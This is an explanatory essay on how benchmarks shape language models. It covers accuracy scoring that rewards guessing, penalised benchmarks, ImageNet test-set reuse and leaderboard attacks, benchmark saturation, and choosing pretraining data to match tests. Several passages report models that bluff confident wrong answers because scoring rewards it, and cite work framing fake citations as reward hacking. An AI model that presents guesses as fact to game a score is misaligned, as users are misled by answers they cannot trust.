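OpenAI's post about its research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much accuracy leaves out. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. On accuracy, o4-mini scores two points higher, but a penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know".

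A revised version of the research appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It reran the comparison with two prompts, one with only the question and one that also told the model to always make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
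| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. Abstaining had therefore been sensible unless errors do very little harm. The two models' results also became almost indistinguishable, which suggests that they know about equally much and that their very different error rates come mainly from how readily they answer.

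The experiment doesn't establish why o4-mini answers so readily, because it changed the prompts and not the training. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the scoring rule. In a talk on the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". In its post, OpenAI also concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and blames the incentive they give developers.

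### What pretraining contributes

Scoring can't be the only cause, because models produce falsehoods before anyone grades their answers. After pretraining, a model reproduces the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues relate its errors to an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile that is half true statements and half random errors, and accept every statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly, then

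$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false responses. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small.

Suppose some birthdays never appeared in the training text, and the text always gives a date when it discusses a birthday. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model sorts statements about these birthdays no better than chance. That makes err_iiv one half and the first term 1. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny. The model will therefore get nearly all of these birthdays wrong.

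The researchers estimate how many facts are in this position by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala derived a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the newer work extends it to models that can abstain.

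The single-occurrence estimate doesn't account for every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, but models are notorious for inventing references. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Some errors don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which works through the word letter by letter, reliably gives the correct count of one.

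Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that looks up a fixed set of answers, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The disagreement arises partly because the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, which would seem to include abstaining.

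Nobody has measured what share of hallucination comes from pretraining and what share from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally ignorant on both kinds, but an honest reply differs between them.

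Human ratings can also push models towards guessing after pretraining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to give such answers. A developer could therefore fix the scoring of every benchmark and still train a model to bluff.

### Telling a model what an error costs

The *Nature* paper also put SimpleQA to four leading models with and without a statement of the scoring rule. It described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. One safeguard had the model answer twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. These are the average scores when an error costs one point:

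| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they had the rule, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero.

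The safeguard also shows that a scoring rule can influence a developer who never trains on the test. When no scoring rule was stated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. A team that ranks versions by accuracy would reject this change, while a team that deducts a point per error would adopt it because the score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28. The paper reports that the safeguard also improves accuracy when the question requires a guess, but in that condition it picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the gain doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

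Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, a weakness of stated thresholds that the paper acknowledges. A model that abstains properly at a stated 75% might still present a guess as fact when asked a question that gives no threshold. Dividing replies into right, wrong and abstaining is also crude, because it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912" and treats a wrong expansion of an acronym the same as a wrong weight limit for a lift.

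### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The best-known benchmark that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

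The penalty for wrong answers changes which models score well. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general ability but poorly on this benchmark, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on it. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, at 33.

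The ranking still depends on the penalty for wrong answers. In the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (v1.1), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, and its published figures imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon ranks above Fable only if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point, so a student making flashcards and a pharmacist checking a dose might reasonably choose different models.

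Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. Used alone, this rate rewards abstaining. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI's post explains how this can happen. A small model with no Māori can abstain when given a question in that language, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

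Leading models have improved a great deal on this test. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which works out to a net score of about 14. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, even though the revision removed saturated questions and lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains, because scores on public and private questions differ by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. Artificial Analysis has also made the test part of its headline index, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues wanted. It's hard to tell whether the index caused the improvement, since developers had other reasons to reduce hallucinations.

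Other evals now count errors too. The *Nature* paper notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score with the same one-point penalty. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, cites Kalai and colleagues and measures knowledge and abstention separately. With high-effort thinking, all six Jais models usually abstained when they couldn't give the right answer, while two of the three frontier models in the comparison usually guessed.

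It is less clear whether any developer uses such a rule as a training reward. The Jais figures are test results, and a developer can measure abstention without rewarding it. OpenAI's post reports lower hallucination rates in its newer models but doesn't attribute them to a penalty in training. OpenAI's prose specification, the Model Spec, says a model should admit uncertainty rather than give a confident answer that may be wrong. Most of the benchmarks the company uses to advertise its newer models still give no points for admitting uncertainty.

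## ImageNet: ten years of tuning against one test set

Right-or-wrong scoring may push models towards guessing, but it still counts right answers correctly. Throughout the 2010s, image-recognition researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They tuned their models against the same test images for years, and some feared that the accuracy figures themselves would become misleading. Statistical theory predicted that such tuning could make the results worthless.

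The ImageNet task is to name the subject of a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. The dataset's creators gathered candidate pictures from sites such as Flickr and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept a picture only if a convincing majority of workers agreed that it showed the intended object. The test therefore specified the ability to recognise things that most people recognise easily, and left out the pictures that people disagreed about.

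ImageNet soon became the goal of the whole field. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls companies competing fiercely to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom behind this competition: a new method has to beat the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away until the end, but most ImageNet papers reported on models developed and tested on the same 50,000 images.

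### What theory predicted

A test score estimates the share of all such photographs that a model would name correctly. If that share is 76%, the model's score on 50,000 photographs will usually fall within 0.4 points of it. Someone who tries many models will find a few whose scores are more than 0.4 points too high by chance, and those models tend to rank highest.

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before looking at any scores. By a standard inequality, the chance that at least one score on n images is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Solving for ε, the largest error grows like

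$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

With n = 50,000 and k = 1,000, this comes to about 1 point, up to constants. Trying a million models would make it only 1.4 times larger, because the logarithm doubles.

However, researchers don't fix their models in advance. They look at a score, keep the change that seemed to help and build the next model on top of it. Each score is a small clue about the test answers, and a later model can combine the clues. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the worst case for this adaptive use as an error that grows like

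$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For the same 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that error is about 14 points. The best model of 2018 scored 26 points higher than AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep-learning boom, so a 14-point error could have accounted for about half the apparent progress.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this worst case. On a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, for example, the attacker could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. Each remaining set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. By a rough calculation, the final submission would score about 61% on the test. It would score 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

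### New photographs, lower scores, nearly the same ranking

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new version of the test to check how much damage a decade of reuse had done (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. They mixed in some of the original test images and showed each picture to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers, using the original instructions. They recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the target object. For each category, they then picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, for a total of 10,000.

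They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, drawing 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original images.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
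| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress, which at first seems like the severe failure that theory predicted.

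But the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If tuning had produced false progress, they should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The researchers concluded that overfitting probably hadn't caused the drop. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would also leave the ranking intact.

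Their other explanation was that the new pictures were harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. One used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. The other used the most frequently selected pictures in each category, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The way pictures were selected, a detail most papers would leave to an appendix, moved accuracy by 14 points, about the range across all the convolutional networks (the dominant type of image model) developed since AlexNet. Claims that a model had reached "human-level" accuracy on ImageNet therefore depended heavily on which pictures ImageNet's creators had kept.

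Recht and colleagues had matched the new images' selection frequencies to the originals', so it was still odd that the new images were harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with two piles of coins. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin's record matches those of the rigged coins, but it will land heads only half the time in later flips.

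The pool from Flickr contained many mediocre pictures, whereas the originals had already passed a quality check. When ten workers gave a new picture and an original the same score, the new picture's score was more likely to be too high by chance. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, applied to the test's pictures instead of the models.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 workers. Workers selected the originals 85.2% of the time and the new pictures 80.7%, whereas in the first study they had selected the new pictures slightly more often. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop. A uniform penalty from years of tuning could therefore explain much less of the drop than it could have before the correction.

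### Evidence from 120 competitions

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are only two benchmarks, and rebuilding a test takes a lot of work. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found an easier source of evidence in Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle divides each contest's test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but they see their private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. If they have overfitted to the public part, their private scores should be lower.

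The study covered 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the contests scored on accuracy, the one with the most submissions was about predicting voting outcomes. It had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. For those numbers, the worst-case formula allows an error of about 38 percentage points. The public and private scores were nearly identical, even among the top tenth of submissions.

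In 33 of the 34 contests scored on accuracy, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that the two parts of its test set differed by more than chance would explain. Two further contests had large gaps between public and private scores among their top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had thousands of examples but took them all from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues found more small gaps than chance should produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, though it usually accounted for less than one point of accuracy.

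### Why the worst case did not happen

One reason is that the models resembled each other. Mania and colleagues compared the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. On 27.8% of the images, all 66 models were right, and on 4.7% all 66 were wrong.

When two models make nearly the same mistakes, a lucky draw of test images raises both scores by nearly the same amount. The difference between their scores is therefore more reliable than either score alone, and trying the second model gives a researcher little extra chance of getting a high score by luck. Mania and colleagues calculate that a researcher could test 257,397 models on ImageNet, if the models were fixed in advance, and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of the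 model's true accuracy. Accounting for the models' similarity makes this number about four times larger.

Researchers also use much less of the available feedback than an attacker would. The majority-vote attack depends on hundreds of mediocre submissions, but Blum and Hardt suggest that most people only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore the scores of those that don't. ImageNet's large number of categories may also have helped. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives evidence that having more categories makes a test harder to overfit. Intuitively, a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so a score reveals less about which guesses were right. No study has measured how much each reason contributed.

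### Two ways to make a test last longer

A test's owner can also deliberately limit the feedback. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout", in which a program keeps the held-out data and compares each model's result on it with the result on the training data. If the two are close, the program confirms only that, which reveals a single bit of information. If they differ by too much, the model has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out result with random noise added.

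The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here it prevents any one test example from having much effect on the answers. The holdout can support an enormous number of checks as long as few of them detect overfitting, and the limit on those detections grows with the square of the holdout's size. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, notes that companies face the same problem when they test every improvement to a product on one internal dataset.

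Blum and Hardt designed a simpler device for public competitions, which they call the Ladder. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. An attacker who submits random guesses will soon stop beating the old record and then learn almost nothing. The leaderboard's error grows at most like

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

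For 50,000 test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is about 7 points after 1,000 submissions and 8 after a million, again up to constants. An ordinary leaderboard's would exceed 100 points by then. The Ladder achieves this by not giving accurate scores for losing submissions, since a leaderboard doesn't need them.

The Ladder also did little harm when nobody was trying to exploit it. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest through it, and the few changes among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported a weakness in the Ladder that lets competitors overfit severely when the test set is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the error bound shrinks like n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and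 logarithms, this roughly halves the bound for a test set of 50,000 examples.

Both devices work only if the owner keeps the answers secret. Neither could have protected the ImageNet images that researchers actually used, because anyone could download them with their labels and calculate their own score.

### Language models can meet the test before taking it

The formulas for k and n assume that developers learn about a test only through its scores. ImageNet models mostly learned from a known set of photographs, separate from the test. Language models learn from web text that can include the test's answers, and this contamination breaks the assumption. A model that has memorised the answers can score 100% on its first attempt, when k is 1, so limiting its developer to one submission a year would make no difference.

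The closest equivalent of the ImageNet replication is Scale AI's GSM1K, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The ImageNet models all lost a similar amount of accuracy on the new test, but the models tested on GSM1K, now long out of date, lost uneven amounts. Uneven losses are worse for someone choosing a model because the old test can then rank the wrong one first.

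This matters more because Hardt regards rankings as the main thing benchmarks reliably produce. His essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were different, as they usually are even between similar datasets.

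Unlike those designs, which were all trained on the same images, language models are trained on different data, so their ranking can partly reflect how much each one's training prepared it for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by giving their models the same extra preparation. This takes much less compute than retraining each model from scratch, but outsiders can do it only with models they can fine-tune.

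Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, which Hardt traces to the theory of voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the field needs a theory of when benchmarks work, since it relied on them for decades without one.

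### Do benchmarks wear out with age?

ImageNet did eventually stop being useful for comparing the best models, but mainly because most new ones score close to its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one they took the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divided it by the statistical error SE, and converted the result into an index between 0 and 1:

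$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

An index near 1 means the gap among the top five is small compared with the noise. The 29 of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban's survey cites as saturated are those with an index of at least 0.7.

The exact count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the top five models score between 88% and 90% on 10,000 questions. With the square root, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000, the same gap is 4.5 times the statistical error and the index is practically zero. When they tried the full number, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Their comparisons between benchmarks are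 therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age still mattered in an analysis that included other properties. The link with size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Using more questions is still good advice, since a 100-question test can't reliably separate models that are 2 points apart.

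Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they warn developers not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from memorising the answers. It can't stop them from improving until they all score 95%, so a private test can be saturated and still give accurate scores.

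Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mostly because they were newer. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. A faulty grader can also make top scores bunch together, as on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions.

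Akhtar and colleagues suggest refreshing benchmarks regularly, for example by collecting new questions that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns about this approach. The group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when developers alternate between training models and collecting examples that defeat them. For a large test that ranks models using labels from unreliable annotators, the group recommends labelling more examples once each rather than having several people check the same ones.

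## Choosing pretraining data to match benchmarks

Unlike most ImageNet researchers, language model developers choose their own training data, and they have far more text than they want to use. DCLM-RefinedWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains 24 trillion tokens, and a developer might keep a tenth of them. Developers usually try to keep the highest-quality text.

Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that the "quality" of pretraining data means little without a specified task. Whether a mathematical proof is better training text than a poem, for example, depends on what the model is for. In practice, developers try a filter, train a model on the text it keeps, and adjust the filter based on benchmark scores, which makes the benchmarks the target even if nobody intended it.

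DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filter, is a small classifier that favours web pages resembling two collections: answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and OpenHermes-2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and responses. Its developers chose this pair by testing candidates against benchmarks.

### Using the benchmark to pick the text

Mizrahi and colleagues skipped the trial and error and chose pretraining data to match the benchmarks directly, using a method they called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). They took more than 14,000 examples from the practice sets of ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, and sampled 10 million web documents. An embedding model then turned each example and document into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content.

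For each benchmark example, the team ranked the 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score was its best rank for any example, so a page on why metal feels colder than wood could score highly because of one science question, even if it was irrelevant to the others. When the team scored documents by average relevance instead, the resulting model's accuracy on the ten benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 58.2%.

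Comparing billions of documents with 14,000 examples would take too much computing power, so the team trained a lightweight classifier to separate the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They then ran it over the whole collection and kept the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

A simpler method is to train the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. That classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained on its selections scored only 59.7%. Telling the two apart is easy, and the team suspects that the harder task of ranking web pages teaches the classifier more useful features.

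Leaked test questions don't explain BETR's results. Removing passages from DCLM-RefinedWeb that overlapped with the tests lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. Choosing documents to match the test questions instead of the benchmarks' training questions raised it by only 0.1 points. Even the best-matching documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so BETR was mostly finding pages on related subjects.

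### What the matching gained

A filter that helps a small model might not help a large one, so the team trained over 500 models, using between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² arithmetic operations each. For each of 11 datasets they trained 53 models, with up to 6.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and up to 152 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a curve to each benchmark's prediction error L:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

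N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The team estimated the other quantities from the 53 models. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The team used a second curve to convert error into accuracy, then calculated how much computation was needed to reach a given score with each dataset.

Models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much computation to match BETR on the ten benchmarks, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. The 2.1 figure combines 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb with 2.5 on a second collection, Nemotron-CC. On each collection, BETR beat every other filter on nine of the ten tasks.

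The benefit varied widely between tasks. On Nemotron-CC, training on unfiltered text took 10.4 times as much computation to match BETR on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The team attributes this to science facts being concentrated in particular documents, whereas almost any text gives practice with pronouns.

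BETR's advantage over unfiltered text also depends on how strictly it filters. On Nemotron-CC, keeping only the top 3% of tokens worked best for small training runs, but larger runs did better with more text. The team fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep, where C is the number of operations:

$$F_{\mathrm{opt}} = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the best percentage of text to keep by about 1.8. The team tested only four settings (3%, 10%, 30% and 100%). It expects 30% to be the best at 10²³ operations, which is more computation than any run used to fit the formula. For DCLM-RefinedWeb, the corresponding prediction is 10%. Larger models seem to need less filtering, but how much less depends on the text.

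### What it cost elsewhere

The team also assembled 39 other benchmarks, none of which overlapped with the first ten. They made one version of BETR that aimed at the ten and another that aimed at the 39, and trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. These are the average scores:

| Filter | DCLM-RefinedWeb: the ten | DCLM-RefinedWeb: the 39 | Nemotron-CC: the ten | Nemotron-CC: the 39 |
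|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, selecting data to match the ten benchmarks produced a model that scored 1.7 points higher than DCLM-Baseline on those ten and 2.1 points lower on the other 39. On those 39, the model did no better than one trained on unfiltered text. On symbolic problems, such as SAT mathematics and logical deduction, it scored 20.8, against 22.5 for the model trained on unfiltered text. The loss was smaller on Nemotron-CC, where the model still beat the one trained on unfiltered text by 3.5 points on the 39.

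Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. Filtering for all ten benchmarks still produced a model that was weaker elsewhere, even though the benchmarks cover science, trivia, common sense and language understanding, which looks like a reasonable sample of what a general model should know.

Aiming at the 39 benchmarks worked better as a general strategy. The resulting filter matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks it wasn't aimed at, although its 0.2-point lead on DCLM-RefinedWeb is within the variation between training runs. Variety seems to matter, because adding benchmarks made no difference up to about five and then steadily improved the scores. The filter still made some results worse, such as those on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where models trained on the filtered text needed at least twice as much computation to match models trained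 on unfiltered text.

It's surprising that this filter beat DCLM-Baseline by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on the benchmarks it targeted. One possible reason is that the 39 benchmarks come from the evaluation suite of the team that created DCLM-Baseline. If that team used them when choosing its own filter, DCLM-Baseline was already optimised for them.

The two filters reached nearly the same scores while keeping quite different text, agreeing on only 32% of the documents in their top tenth. This is evidence against the idea that some web pages are simply better than others and that a good filter finds them.

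It's also unclear how much of this matters in a finished product. The team didn't check whether the differences remain after fine-tuning, and it used only English text. It also assumed an unlimited supply of text. Commercial models often train on over 15 trillion tokens, but the top tenth of Nemotron-CC holds 630 billion.

### Practising a kind of question

BETR is an open and deliberate form of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task", which means using any knowledge about a test during training without training on its questions. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark scores.

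"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" found that newer models no longer outperformed older ones on MMLU and GSM8K after all the models were fine-tuned on the same task data. The newer models' original lead could have come from greater familiarity with the test format or greater knowledge of the subject.

The evidence suggests that newer models lead on MMLU mostly because they are better at answering lettered questions. MMLU lists four lettered answers and asks for a letter. ARC, a set of science questions, normally has no letters, and the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. On ARC in this form, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Rewriting the ARC questions with lettered answers gave the newer models a large lead, and removing the letters from MMLU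 made their lead there disappear. Neither change affected the facts a model needed to know.

The case is weaker for GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. The practice set had about 600,000 problems, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the form of the test. The newer models may have scored higher because they had seen more mathematics during pretraining, and a parent who wants help with a child's homework would count that as a real improvement.

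In either case, training all 56 models on the same practice material moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved by 21. This adjustment also reduced the apparent improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computation to about a sixth of its original size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "high-quality" datasets score well partly because they contain more text resembling the tests. They point to DCLM-Baseline, whose filter selects pages similar to OpenHermes-2.5, a popular fine-tuning dataset. The same suspicion applies to BETR, though MMLU's format can't fully explain BETR's gains. When Mizrahi and colleagues studied computation, they scored MMLU without the answer letters, and training on unfiltered text still took over five times as much computation to match BETR's score.

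### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend letting all language models train on the test task, since nobody can reliably detect or forbid it. Olympic organisers treated altitude training the same way. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Games in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

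Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on a large scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. Before testing, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 models.

Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means the benchmarks agree as often as they disagree. Before the practice, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of model pairs. Afterwards it averaged 0.76, so they disagreed on about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which one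 might expect to agree anyway, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

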